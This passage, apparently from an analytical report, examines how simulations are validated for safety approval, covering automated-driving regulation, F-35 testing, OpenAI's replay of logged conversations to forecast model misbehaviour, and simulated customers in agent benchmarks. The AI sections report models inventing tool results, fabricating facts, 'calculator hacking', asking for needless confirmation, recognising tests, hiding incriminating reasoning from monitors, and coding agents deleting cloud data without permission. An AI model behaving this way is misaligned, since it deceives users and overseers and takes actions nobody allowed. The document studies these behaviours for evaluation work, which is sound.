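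If a real car travelling at 50 km/h detects a pedestrian 0.3 seconds late, it travels about 4 metres further before braking. A car that stops 3 metres short of the pedestrian in a simulation without this delay would therefore hit the pedestrian on the road. Leaving the delay out of the simulation is reasonable if track tests with real sensors cover late detection.

### The UN rules of June 2026

On 24 June 2026, UNECE's vehicle forum adopted the first global rules for automated driving systems, as Bennett Jones' *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) reports. The rules are split into two texts because countries belong to different treaties and certify vehicles differently. UN Regulation No. 185 falls under a 1958 agreement and covers the approval of vehicles by authorities. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 falls under a 1998 agreement, to which the United States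 is a party.

The June vote did not make either text binding on manufacturers. The United Nations (2026) sent the draft of Regulation No. 185 to the contracting parties on 30 July, and it counts as adopted unless more than one-fifth of them object within six months. It would then enter into force immediately, except in countries that have objected or given notice that they will delay applying it. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) gave a date for entry into force about a month after the vote, which can't be right for this regulation. A UNECE official told the news agency AFP that he expected it to enter into force in January 2027, according to CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*.

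According to the *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) from NHTSA, the US road safety agency, each party is expected to start incorporating all or part of a global technical regulation into its national rules. A party that finds it cannot do so notifies the forum in writing and gives the reason.

Both texts require evidence from virtual, track and real-world testing. UNECE's *ADS* (2026), a summary of the global regulation, lists all three, and UN News describes the same combination for the framework as a whole. A manufacturer therefore can't replace all its track or road tests with simulation. It must also show that its test environments, including the virtual ones, are credible.

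How much of each kind of test is enough depends largely on the safety case, the manufacturer's documented argument that the vehicle is acceptably safe. According to a session report in UNECE's *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), the drafts rely more on the safety case, audits of the company's safety management, and monitoring after release than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria.

The draft global regulation requires the manufacturer to state what the simulator is for and list its limitations, assumptions and sources of uncertainty, according to London's *Simulation Just Became a Legal Requirement*. The manufacturer must also document estimates of the numerical error, review the results of validation tests and explain any discrepancy between simulation and reality. London works for rFpro, which sells driving simulators and gains from rules that make them necessary.

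Explaining a discrepancy doesn't remove it, however. A manufacturer could correctly document that its simulator lacks a sensor delay, like the one Wagner and colleagues found, and its simulated near misses would still look too safe. The authority then has to judge whether the error could have changed a verdict.

The draft sets no minimum accuracy and instead requires the quality of the simulation to be proportionate to the risk. London attributes this choice to the difficulty of comparing simulators whose accuracy depends on their configuration. A better reason is that a simulator is valid only for a particular purpose, so no single limit would suit every use. But without limits for each purpose, two authorities can reach different conclusions from the same evidence.

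UNECE has been drafting guidance to reduce such differences. Its *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026) is meant to help manufacturers and authorities interpret the requirements and decide what evidence meets them. China's representative told UNECE that her country was writing more detailed national rules based on the draft global regulation.

London also describes suppliers' share of the work. rFpro validates its environment, object and sensor models separately and documents the range in which each is valid. It compared its lighting, fog and cloud models with theoretical data, and its camera model with theoretical and experimental data. Comparing a model with theory alone is closer to verification than to validation. A supplier also can't know what a customer will connect to its camera model, however good the model is.

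### What the authority checks for itself

Approval authorities can check the manufacturer's results. Under Regulation No. 185, an assessor can run confirmatory tests, choosing scenarios based on the driving function, the conditions it was designed for and the claims in the safety case. The European Commission's *ADS* (2026), an April proposal to clarify this provision, says that these tests may also be virtual, and that they should stay within the simulator's scope and capability.

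It matters a great deal which kind the assessor chooses. Suppose 1% of the scenarios that passed in the manufacturer's simulator would fail in reality. If the assessor picks 20 of them at random and repeats them on a track, the chance of seeing at least one failure is

1 − 0.99<sup>20</sup> ≈ 18%.

A 95% chance of finding the fault would take about 300 track tests. If the assessor instead repeats the manufacturer's tests in the same simulator, they will normally pass again, no matter how many there are. Virtual confirmatory tests can still find misreported results or dangerous scenarios that the manufacturer never tried, but they can't find a fault that the simulator doesn't reproduce.

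Officials are also considering whether virtual tests could replace physical ones in other UN vehicle rules. GlobalAutoRegs, a website that follows these negotiations, reports that the United Kingdom and the European Commission presented a proposal based on Regulation No. 185 at a workshop. The participants had not yet decided what qualifications authorities and test laboratories need, how many levels of credibility to distinguish, or how to handle uncertainty and safety margins.

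An authority could require a margin to allow for the simulator's error. Suppose a rule requires a car to stop before it touches an obstacle, and comparisons on a track show that the simulator can be wrong by up to half a metre. The authority would then accept a simulated stop only if it left at least half a metre between the car and the obstacle. A margin measured on dry asphalt may be far too small on ice.

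### European rules and an ISO specification

The European Union had its own rules for fully automated vehicles before the UN vote. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) applies directly in all member states, and *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) amended it in March 2026. The listed test scenarios include cut-ins, stationary obstacles that appear when the vehicle ahead changes lanes, and parking. A separate part covers the credibility of the "virtual toolchain", meaning the simulator and the programs around it. The JRC, the Commission's research centre, has written technical guidance for assessing that credibility.

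As adopted in 2022, that part of the regulation allows a manufacturer to validate single models (such as a radar model or a brake model), the vehicle or the sensors together with the simulated environment, or the integrated simulator. Which of these it needs to validate depends on the structure and purpose of the simulator. The manufacturer chooses the measures of agreement and the limits, then has to show that the simulator meets them. Sargent's advice to fix the required accuracy in advance is particularly important here because the manufacturer sets the limits for its own simulator.

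*Why Model Credibility Isn't Enough* describes the European rules as a useful baseline, but general, qualitative and aimed more at certification than at scientific rigour. It calls for less reliance on what companies declare about their models and more on evidence that others can verify. Even with good reports on every layer, an authority has no settled way to combine them into a judgement of the whole simulator.

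A specification from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) may make the reports easier to compare. Highways News' *First international standard for trusted simulation for automated vehicles published* announced ISO/PAS 34506:2026 in November 2026. The specification covers a simulator's performance, how developers built it, and how testers use it. Agreement with track data belongs under performance. But a simulator that matched the track data could still mislead if its developers later changed the tyre model without repeating the comparison, or if a tester used it for snow when all the recordings came from dry roads.

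The document is a "publicly available specification" (PAS), which ISO can publish faster and with less agreement than a full international standard, although Highways News calls it a standard. After a few years, ISO has to convert it to another type of document or withdraw it. Manufacturers can use it to support an application under Regulation No. 185, but they must still meet the regulation's own requirements.

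### A fighter aircraft and threats that no range could supply

Military testers have relied on simulation for trials they could not stage live. The Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, who judges whether new weapons work in realistic combat, wanted the F-35 fighter tested against large numbers of modern air defences and enemy aircraft. US test ranges had too few realistic copies of some of these threats and none of others. The military therefore built the Joint Simulation Environment at a naval air station in Maryland. Pilots there sit in simulated cockpits and fly against simulated threats, and the simulator runs the aircraft's own software.

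The Pentagon chose this government-run simulator in 2015, after abandoning plans to use one from the manufacturer, Lockheed Martin. Formal operational testing with real aircraft began in December 2018. The simulator wasn't ready, partly because the team still had to validate it against flight-test data, and pilots finished the 64 simulated trials only in September 2023. The Pentagon approved full-rate production in March 2024. Simulation replaced only some of the live tests, and crews still flew missions over open-air ranges and released real weapons.

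Flight-test data can show whether a simulated F-35 flies and detects targets like a real one, but they are less useful for checking the simulated enemy. Testers ran the trials in the simulator because the ranges lacked those threats, so they had no recordings of the F-35 facing them in such numbers. They had to rely on intelligence about foreign equipment and on models of how radars and missiles work. Oliver and colleagues say this kind of extrapolation needs its own argument. The alternative was to leave the most demanding missions untested, even though those missions justify a fighter's price.

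Eight years is also a long time to prepare one simulator for one aircraft. A company that changes its driving software every few weeks would need to decide much faster which earlier comparisons are still valid.

### What the EU asks of general-purpose AI

Developers of general-purpose AI models have far less detailed instructions. The EU's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) is a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety and security chapter, which applies to the most capable models, calls for rigorous evaluations with "external validity", meaning that the results represent the model's behaviour outside the test environment. Companies also have to keep watching for risks after release.

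The chapter has the same aim as the driving rules but no counterpart to the European list of layers and combinations to validate. To meet an equivalent of the driving rules, a company that tests a model with simulated users and simulated tools would have to compare the simulated users with real ones, state for which languages and tasks the comparison holds, and explain any differences, such as simulated users giving up less often. Under the Code, the company could include this work in its case for external validity or offer a different argument.

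Some of this vagueness is reasonable. Testers can agree on what it means for a car to stop two metres too late, but they have no comparable scale for how unrealistic a simulated user is. There are also few recordings of real use to compare with for many of the risks in the chapter, such as help with biological weapons. Neither set of rules has a general numerical limit on the mismatch, but the driving rules are more precise about the evidence a company has to show, so an assessor can notice when any is missing.

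### Uncertainty after approval

Eriksson (2026), in *A Laboratory on the Road*, argues that the European driving rules never resolve the uncertainty about how an automated vehicle will behave. The rules limit the conditions in which it may drive itself, assess its overall behaviour in scenarios rather than how its components work, and rely on road tests and on surveillance after it goes on sale. In his view, this removes the boundary between testing and deployment, and the public become subjects in a "continuously extended laboratory". Regulators keep adjusting both the rules and the technology while the cars are on the market.

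His description also fits the newer UN rules, because they rely heavily on monitoring after release. UN News reports that vehicles must carry a system that stores safety-relevant data. Those recordings could be the best validation data a manufacturer gets, because they come from the final car in ordinary traffic, but they only become available after the authority has made its decision.

Other road users have also not agreed to take part in live tests. A pedestrian who meets an automated car at a crossing cannot opt out the way a passenger can.

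The case for simulation is that live tests can't establish a car's safety before deployment either. Highways News notes that testing every situation on public roads is impractical and sometimes unsafe. A track test can use a dummy in place of a child who runs into the road, but it can't reproduce a crowded street outside a school. If authorities refused all simulated evidence, they would have to approve cars tested in fewer dangerous situations or approve none.

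That is a good argument for using simulation, but it doesn't answer Eriksson's objection about who bears the remaining risk. *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026), a statement from the FIA, the international federation of motoring organisations, supports the UN rules but calls them the beginning of an evolving framework, not a definitive validation of the technology.

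That risk depends heavily on the size of the first fleet. Suppose a simulator has missed a fault that causes a serious crash once in 10 million kilometres. If a company starts with 1,000 cars that each drive 50,000 kilometres a year, the fleet will cover 50 million kilometres in its first year and have about five such crashes. With 100 cars, the expected number is 0.5, and there is about a 61% chance that the fault causes no crash that year. A small fleet puts fewer people at risk, but a year without a crash is weak evidence that the simulator was right. The company may still take it as a reason to put the other 900 cars on the road.

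## Replaying logged conversations to forecast a model's behaviour

Developers of chat models have logs of millions of people using a similar product, which the maker of a first automated fleet lacks. Before releasing a new model, OpenAI replays such logs with it and counts how often it misbehaves. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes this method, called deployment simulation, and compares its forecasts with the rates OpenAI measured after release.

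Replayed conversations use real users' messages instead of a simulated customer's, so only the grader and the model's environment, such as web search, still need to be validated.

### Five steps

1. Draw user messages at random from recent conversations with the old model. Keep each conversation up to and including that message, and delete the rest.
2. Let the new model (the "candidate") write the next reply in an environment that resembles ChatGPT.
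3. Run an automated audit that searches the replies for kinds of misbehaviour nobody has listed yet.
4. Add any new kinds to the list and fix a grader prompt for each. The share of replies that a grader flags is the forecast for that behaviour.
5. After release, run the same graders on the new model's real conversations and compare the rates.

If a user asked the old model about a tax form, got an answer and asked a follow-up question, the replay keeps those three messages and has the new model answer the follow-up. It drops whatever the user wrote next, because the user was responding to the old model's second answer. Stopping after one reply avoids the problem that makes long replays of driving logs unreliable, where recorded road users don't react to what the new software does.

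A replayed conversation still contains the old model's earlier answers, which the new model might have written differently. The new model may also receive different traffic from the old one.

### Four releases and twenty behaviours

Williams and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations with the "Thinking" versions of four models that OpenAI released between August 2025 and March 2026: GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. These versions write out their reasoning (the chain of thought) before they answer. The conversations came from users who allow OpenAI to use their data for improving models. The dataset excluded business accounts, software that calls the models directly, and conversations with attached files, so the forecasts don't cover those uses.

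The graders, which ran on GPT-5 Thinking, looked for 20 behaviours. Eleven were kinds of disallowed content, such as harassment or help with violent crime. Most of the other nine were forms of deception, such as inventing the results of a web search or claiming to have finished a task.

The team compared the method with two simpler forecasts. One assumes each behaviour will stay as common as it was with the previous model. The other uses difficult prompts from real conversations in which earlier models had misbehaved. OpenAI already used these prompts in its safety reports, but they cover only nine of the behaviours, all involving disallowed content.

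### Will a behaviour become more or less common?

Across the nine behaviours that both methods cover, 13 rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between consecutive releases. Deployment simulation predicted the direction of change correctly in 12 of these cases (92%), and the difficult prompts in 7 (54%). With smaller changes included, deployment simulation was correct in 20 of 27 cases and the difficult prompts in 16.

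Most of deployment simulation's lead over the difficult prompts comes from three cases about extremism, which account for half of the difficult prompts' six errors. None of the models gave an unsafe answer to any of the extremism prompts, so the test predicted no change, which counted as wrong all three times. This is a real weakness in the difficult prompts, since a test that every model passes can't detect a change. In the other ten cases, deployment simulation was right nine times and the difficult prompts seven times.

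These predictions compare simulated rates for the old and new models, which removes errors that affect both equally. The simulated harassment rate for GPT-5.2, for example, was 37.6 per 100,000 replies, while the real rate was 56.0. A developer who compared the simulated rate for GPT-5.4 with the real rate for GPT-5.2 would have mistaken some of this error for an improvement.

### How common will it be?

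Across 60 forecasts, predicted and actual rates correlated at 0.91 on a log scale. OpenAI's research summary, *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), reports a median error of a factor of 1.5.

Some behaviours are a hundred times as common as others, so even a crude forecast will correlate strongly with the real rates. For GPT-5.4, the correlation calculated from Williams and colleagues' published rates is 0.88 for deployment simulation and 0.87 for a forecast that assumes nothing had changed since GPT-5.2. The median errors are also nearly equal, at factors of 1.47 and 1.53.

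The two methods differed more on individual behaviours. These are some of the rates per 100,000 replies:

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, real | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
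| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The first row is the method's best result. It predicted that invented tool results would triple, and they did. Its worst failure, in the last row, was on calculator hacking, where the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. The forecast was too low by a factor of 21, and anyone who compared it with the GPT-5.2 rate would have expected the behaviour almost to disappear. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that errors of this size limit how far one can rely on the method.

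Deployment simulation was more accurate than the assumption of unchanged rates for 11 of the 20 behaviours. These included 8 of the 11 behaviours whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and 3 of the other 9. The 8-of-11 result makes the simulation look better than it is, because assuming no change is bound to do badly on behaviours chosen for having changed, and a developer doesn't know before release which behaviours those are.

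### A test with a moving forecast

Williams and colleagues registered their hypotheses publicly before the release of GPT-5.4. They scored each forecast by how improbable it made the real result. If the graders flag *K* of *N* replies and the forecast was *p*, the score is

−(1/*N*) × [ *K* log *p* + (*N* − *K*) log(1 − *p*) ],

and lower is better. Under this rule, common behaviours dominate. Underestimating a behaviour by half costs about a hundred times as much if it occurs 300 times per 100,000 replies as it does if it occurs 3 times. The simulation's large error on fabricated facts therefore cost it slightly more than it gained on invented tool results, and calculator hacking put it further behind.

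The forecasts also changed along the way. The team registered a first set on 6 March 2026, before OpenAI released the model. After the release, they made the replay environment more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April, one day before anyone on the team looked at the real rates. They then found two mistakes in the baselines. A programming error had made the difficult prompts look worse than they were, and someone had entered GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts as 74 instead of 267.7. The table gives the *p*-values for the hypothesis that deployment simulation is more accurate:

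| Version | Against unchanged rates | Against difficult prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasts made before release | 0.64 | 0.13 |
| Forecasts after the update | 0.20 | 0.006 |
| Same forecasts, baselines corrected | 0.66 | 0.047 |

The simulation did not significantly outperform the assumption of unchanged rates in any version. Its advantage over difficult prompts is significant only for forecasts the team made after the release, and Williams and colleagues say the final figure shouldn't count as confirmation because they corrected the baselines after seeing the results. The team had not seen the real rates when it updated the forecasts, so it couldn't have tuned them to fit. But a developer deciding whether to release GPT-5.4 would have had only the first version. In its summary, OpenAI calls the GPT-5.4 predictions "pre-registered" and doesn't mention the update.

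### Looking for new kinds of misbehaviour

Calculator hacking was the only new kind of misaligned behaviour the team knew of in ChatGPT traffic during the period. It appeared with GPT-5.1, and the audit in step 3 would have found it before release if OpenAI had run it then. The audit found nothing new in GPT-5.4's real conversations.

Williams and colleagues conclude that GPT-5.4 had no new misaligned behaviour more common than about 3 in 100,000 replies. A behaviour at that rate would appear about 20 times in their sample of 700,000, and almost certainly at least ten times. The conclusion depends on the audit never missing a behaviour with ten or more examples. The only evidence for this is that the audit once found a behaviour that was fairly common and that the team already knew about.

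### Changed traffic or an unfaithful replay

To find the source of an error, Williams and colleagues compare three rates for the same behaviour:

- *A* is the real rate of GPT-5.4 after release.
- *B* is the rate when GPT-5.4 replays conversations from its own traffic.
- *C* is the rate when GPT-5.4 replays conversations from GPT-5.2's traffic, which is the forecast.

*A* and *B* involve the same model and the same kind of traffic, so a difference between them comes from the replay environment. *B* and *C* involve the same model and environment, so a difference between them comes from the change in traffic. The total error is the product of the two:

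*C* / *A* = (*B* / *A*) × (*C* / *B*).

The two errors can cancel. Suppose the real rate is 20 per 100,000, but the model misbehaves only half as often in the replay environment, so *B* is 10. If the old traffic contains twice as many risky requests as the new, *C* is 20 and the forecast matches the real rate. Fixing only one error would then make the forecast worse, as with offsetting errors in a sensor model and a braking model. With a perfect environment but the old traffic, the forecast would be 40.

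For GPT-5.4, the replay environment caused most of the largest errors, including the one for calculator hacking. With a perfect environment, the worst remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. Williams and colleagues suspect the environment fell short mainly because they generated the replies with different software from what serves ChatGPT, a mismatch they have since corrected. OpenAI considers this good news, because fixing software is easier than predicting how users will change.

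Before release, however, a developer has no real traffic from the new model, so neither *A* nor *B* is available. The nearest substitute is to replay the old model on its own traffic and compare the result with its real rates. This comparison can reveal faults in the environment that affect the old model, but not those that matter only for the new one, such as faults in a tool that the new model uses far more often.

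The team sampled from a long period of earlier traffic and later concluded that the most recent conversations might have been better. For many behaviours, the rate varied more while one model was in use than between models. OpenAI also changed its models' instructions during those periods, so users weren't the only possible cause of this variation.

### Simulated tools for coding agents

A coding agent can make hundreds of tool calls before it answers, while a chat reply may involve a web search or two. The agent reads and edits files, runs programs and contacts other computers. The systems it uses have changed since the original conversation, and giving an unreleased model access to live systems could cause the damage the test is meant to predict.

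Williams and colleagues therefore had a second language model play the tools. They used about 120,000 runs of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, from the company's own staff. GPT-5.4 had produced the original runs, GPT-5.5 replayed the last turn of each, and another copy of GPT-5.4 supplied the tools' responses. It had four aids:

- **The original run.** If the new model makes the same call as the old one, it gets the same response, including any connection failure. This helps less when the new model takes a different route.
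- **The code as it was at the time.** The simulator can run commands on a copy in an isolated container and return the real output.
- **A database of earlier tool calls and responses**, which shows what a tool's output normally looks like.
- **Read-only access to network services**, so that the simulator can look up what a request would probably have returned.

To measure realism, the team gave a discriminator, also based on GPT-5.4, one real and one simulated run with the same beginning and asked it which was real. It picked the simulated run 11.6% of the time without the aids and 49.5% of the time with all four, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

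This doesn't show that models misbehave equally often in both settings. As with radar data, a result near 50% may only mean that the discriminator is weak. The team also alternately improved the simulator and this discriminator over eight rounds, so a discriminator that the simulator's prompts had not been adjusted to fool might do better.

A perfect discriminator could also miss a difference that matters. Suppose one real run in 1,000 contains an unusual tool failure, and the agent misbehaves only after such failures. If the simulator never produces them but is otherwise flawless, the discriminator can recognise the real run in one pair out of 1,000 and must guess in the rest. It therefore picks the simulated run 49.95% of the time, even though the simulated rate of misbehaviour is zero.

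Comparing the replayed and original rates of misbehaviour directly is a better test. When GPT-5.4 replayed its own Codex traffic, it misbehaved about as often as in the original runs. OpenAI describes the match as "just about, within error bars". That is encouraging, but rare behaviours have wide error bars, which can hide a considerable difference.

### Does the model recognise a test?

A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would with real users. OpenAI says in a post on how models reason about oversight that awareness of being tested has already influenced the results of alignment evaluations. Real conversations should give a model fewer clues that it is being tested than invented ones do.

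Williams and colleagues measured this in three ways with GPT-5.2. First, they gave a separate copy of the model complete transcripts and asked it to classify each one as real use or a test. Second, they searched the chain of thought for statements that the model was undergoing an alignment test. Third, they looked for "metagaming", meaning any reasoning about how someone might grade or monitor the reply.

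| Measure | Real traffic | Conventional tests |
|---|---|---|
| Transcript classified as a test | 5.4% | 98.9–100% |
| States that it is in an alignment test | 0.018% | 1.2–26.8% |
| Metagaming | 0.12% | 0.84–76% |

The second row includes only alignment tests. On all three measures, the rates for replayed conversations were within a factor of 2.6 of those for real traffic. The model classified 5.1% of the replayed conversations as tests. Conventional tests were often recognisable by their format, such as an exam question or a request for a file called "solution.py". The real conversations that the model mistook for tests were mostly from people trying out its abilities or asking for help with schoolwork.

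The study's results on test recognition come from these replays, in which GPT-5.2 continued its own conversations. They don't cover forecasts, where a new model continues an older model's conversations and the older model's style could be a clue that it's a test.

A replay can also look less like a test than real use does. A commenter on the forum version of *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* points out that models tend to mention testing when a tool returns an error or a file changes unexpectedly, and thinks this explains why they mentioned it less often in replays without simulated tools than in real use. If so, the lower rate is partly due to a flaw in those replays, which leave out the tool failures that occur in real use.

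### Public conversations as a substitute

Outside researchers don't have OpenAI's logs, so Williams and colleagues repeated the replay with 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024. WildChat users had shared their chats in return for free access to older ChatGPT models. The average error was a factor of 2.44, up from 1.75 with OpenAI's recent data. In 63.9% of comparisons between two models, the WildChat rates correctly predicted which would misbehave less, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

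*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) extended the study to five OpenAI models. The predicted rates had a correlation of 0.65 with the real rates, and 95% of them were within a factor of about 11. GPT-5.1 also showed calculator hacking on WildChat conversations at a similar rate to real use, although the models in the original chats could not have done it.

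For the six behaviours most closely tied to tools and longer tasks, Sheahan and Carroll report prediction errors about 37 times as large as for the other behaviours. They also report an average error of only 3.6 across eight misaligned behaviours that include these six, so the two figures must be based on different kinds of average. Larger errors for these six are still plausible, since about two-thirds of the conversations have no more than two user messages and 3% contain only a greeting.

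Companies usually keep the chain of thought private too. When Sheahan and Carroll hid it from the grader, the average error for misaligned behaviours rose from 3.6 to 4.0. The error for concealed uncertainty roughly tripled, because the final answer may not show that the model had doubts.

Sheahan and Carroll also used 10,000 WildChat prompts to rank 15 models from four companies, with GPT-5.4 as the judge. For the 11 models also assessed with Petri, a tool from OpenAI's competitor Anthropic that generates test conversations, the two rankings were nearly identical (Spearman's correlation 0.97). Sheahan and Carroll suggest that both rankings may mostly reflect how well a model handles ordinary requests. They acknowledge that an OpenAI judge could favour OpenAI models. Replacing GPT-5.4 with o3 hardly changed the order, but o3 is also an OpenAI model. Without the other companies' logs, nobody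 can check whether WildChat predicts the real rates of their models.

### Forecasts for later models

OpenAI has since included replays in its system cards, the safety reports it publishes with new models. The *GPT-5.5 System Card* (April 2026) called the method experimental and warned of sometimes significant biases. The replay suggested that GPT-5.5 would fabricate facts more often than GPT-5.4, but OpenAI suspected that removing personal details from the conversations had caused grading errors. The blogger thezvi, in *GPT 5.5*, objected that a company that hasn't had time to investigate such a flaw should assume the worst until it has. If a developer questions only the unwelcome results, the results it accepts will make the model look safer than it is.

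In July, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reported replays of GPT-5.5's traffic with the largest of three new models, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI compared simulated rates for both models, which removes shared errors, and predicted about 40% more disallowed sexual content and about 40% fewer disallowed replies on mental health from Sol. It used a significance level of 10% and didn't correct for the number of behaviours it tested, so testing 20 unchanged behaviours would produce up to two false alarms on average, and could easily produce more.

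The card also compares a replay of GPT-5.5 with the model's real rates, and reports a median error of a factor of 1.2 for disallowed content and 1.5 for misaligned behaviour. But OpenAI did not check its earlier forecasts for GPT-5.5 (step 5), because it had changed the replay software so much that they were no longer comparable with the real rates. This check distinguishes the method from other tests before release, and OpenAI promised to make it a priority in future. A developer could avoid the problem by keeping a working copy of the old software until it has the results.

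Coding agents provided a better check. The simulation predicted that GPT-5.6 Sol would more often take actions that users would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without permission. When OpenAI monitored its own staff's use of the model, it found increases of similar size. In this replay, a discriminator mistook the simulated run for the real one 42% of the time, compared with 47.5% for GPT-5.5. The discriminator was a newer model, so the drop doesn't necessarily mean the simulator became less realistic.

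OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), for its next flagship, reports a simulation with more than 54,000 internal Codex tasks in which Astra received roughly half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. But it also reports that Astra is less likely to reveal incriminating information in its chain of thought, which OpenAI's monitor for coding agents has relied on. Fewer flags could therefore mean less misbehaviour, less visible misbehaviour, or both. Other tests in the card, some of which examine the model's actions, also found an improvement. Tomek Korbak, a co-author of the deployment simulation paper, told the news site Transformer that he was "deeply worried" about the chain of thought revealing less.

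### Errors that the comparison can't reveal

Because the same graders produce the forecast and the later measurement, the two can agree and both be wrong. If a grader misses half of all cases, a forecast of 10 per 100,000 may match a measured rate of 10 when the true rate is 20. False alarms are an equal problem when the behaviour is rare. If a behaviour occurs in 5 of 100,000 replies and the grader wrongly flags one harmless reply in 10,000, about two-thirds of the flags will be false.

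Graders are also weaker on kinds of misbehaviour that their instructions don't mention. In tests for the GPT-5.5 card, OpenAI removed each category's description from the monitor's prompt and reran the monitor on examples of that category. The monitor still rated 95% of the serious cases as at least moderately severe, but it gave fewer than half of them the rating that would normally send them to a human reviewer.

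Replays don't help with very rare events. OpenAI puts the limit in its experiments at about one in 200,000 messages. A disaster that happens once in 10 million conversations has less than a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of a million. Raising that chance to 95% would take about 30 million replayed conversations. Williams and colleagues suggest sampling more heavily from risky conversations and correcting for this afterwards. OpenAI still considers adversarial testing necessary.

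A replay that stops after one reply misses anything that develops over time. For example, a slightly more flattering model might lead users to rely on it more from week to week, but the replay would miss this because it always starts from a conversation that the old model shaped. Simulating several turns did not noticeably improve the estimates in preliminary experiments, but this may not hold for agents that work for hours. OpenAI says in a post on long-running models that an evaluation should match the length of real runs.

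New features cause a similar problem. If a company gives its new model access to users' bank accounts, the old logs will contain no requests to move money. All four models in the study belonged to one series and did broadly similar things, and Williams and colleagues warn against assuming that the results would hold after a sudden change in what a model can do.

OpenAI developed the method, holds the logs, supplies the graders and sells the models. The company registered its forecasts publicly, which limits how much it could adjust them afterwards, and the paper reports results that count against the method. But no other company appears to have published a replication. The closest outside work is *Screen Before You Serve* (2026), in which the bank Nubank tests customer-service agents in simulation before release. The simulated tools return responses in the right format but have no working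 system behind them, so the simulation does not test delays, stored data or side effects. Nubank uses it to screen out bad versions and bases deployment decisions on live results with customers.

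## Simulated users, tools and graders in tests of AI agents

Unlike the recorded user in a replay, a simulated customer can respond to the agent, so a test can continue until the request is resolved. But developers have to show that the simulated customer behaves like a real one. They also have to validate the simulated tools and the grader, because a fault in any of the three can be mistaken for a fault in the agent.

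### When one layer's error looks like another's

τ-bench's grader fails the agent if the final database is wrong, even if the simulated customer caused the mistake. Yao and colleagues describe a simulated customer who didn't check a lamp's features before accepting the agent's recommendation. If it is the wrong lamp, the agent fails. Another customer approved the exchange of one item without knowing that the agent could make only one exchange. Yao and colleagues point out that real customers don't know such rules either, so this behaviour may be realistic.

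In *J-tau* (2026), a Japanese benchmark of the same kind, a language model reviewed the simulated customer's messages. When the simulator that the benchmark adopted was paired with one of the agents, the reviewing model found customer errors in 62.8% of conversations and errors that affected the result in 23.9%.

Simulated tools can mislead in the same way. If a tool reports an order as delivered and later as pending, the agent may appear to contradict itself. τ-bench's shared database makes this unlikely, but a language model that invents each response has no such database to keep its responses consistent.

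A grader can also make a useless agent look careful. If the rules forbid a request, the correct end state may be an unchanged database, which an agent can achieve by doing nothing. *Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) cites an audit in which a do-nothing agent passed 38% of τ-bench's airline tasks.

Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, read 45 failed τ-bench conversations with simulated customers and 45 with people, and judged who had caused each failure:

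| Cause of failure | Simulated customers | People |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | 48.9% | 24.5% |
| Customer | 40.0% | 62.2% |
| Both | 2.2% | 11.1% |
| Other | 8.9% | 2.2% |

A developer who blames the agent for every simulated failure would therefore be wrong about at least 40% of them. The figure for people may be too high, because the participants played customers from written instructions. A participant can misread the instructions and ask for the wrong keyboard, whereas a real customer usually knows which one they want.

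### 451 people in place of the simulated customer

Zhou and colleagues kept τ-bench's tasks, tools and grader and replaced only the customer. They had 451 people living in the United States play the customer in chats with an agent that ran on GPT-5.2, then answer a survey about the agent. The participants held three conversations for each of the 165 tasks. The team then had 31 language models play the same customers with the same agent.

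Their User-Sim Index runs from 0 to 100 and averages six components with equal weight. Four describe behaviour: communication style, how much information the customer gives and how early, clarification, and reactions to errors. For each feature of behaviour, such as the share of polite messages, they compare the simulator's value *M* with the human value *H*:

score = 100 × 2 min(*M*, *H*) / (*M* + *H*).

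GPT-4o used polite words in 49.0% of its messages, and people used them in 15.3% of theirs, for a score of 48. 1.0% of GPT-4o's messages had three words or fewer, compared with 29.0% of people's, for a score of 7.

The fifth component compares the agent's success rates with simulated and human users. Zhou and colleagues sort the tasks into five groups by difficulty and average the gap between the two rates, weighting each group by its number of tasks. This average is the calibration error. The sixth component measures how closely the simulator's survey answers match people's.

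| Customer | Style | Information | Clarification | Reaction to errors | Survey | Calibration error | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 87.4 | 97.9 | 88.0 | 93.5 | 97.4 | 0.081 | 92.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 45.1 | 86.6 | 74.5 | 87.6 | 74.3 | 0.119 | 76.0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 51.6 | 88.9 | 68.2 | 76.9 | 73.7 | 0.111 | 74.7 |
| GPT-5.1 | 47.3 | 77.4 | 73.3 | 88.1 | 72.1 | 0.172 | 73.5 |
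| GPT-3.5-turbo | 39.9 | 74.1 | 58.5 | 59.9 | 73.9 | 0.339 | 62.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 38.4 | 73.5 | 56.0 | 43.6 | 68.8 | 0.086 | 61.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 44.1 | 67.1 | 48.9 | 45.3 | 75.1 | 0.101 | 61.7 |

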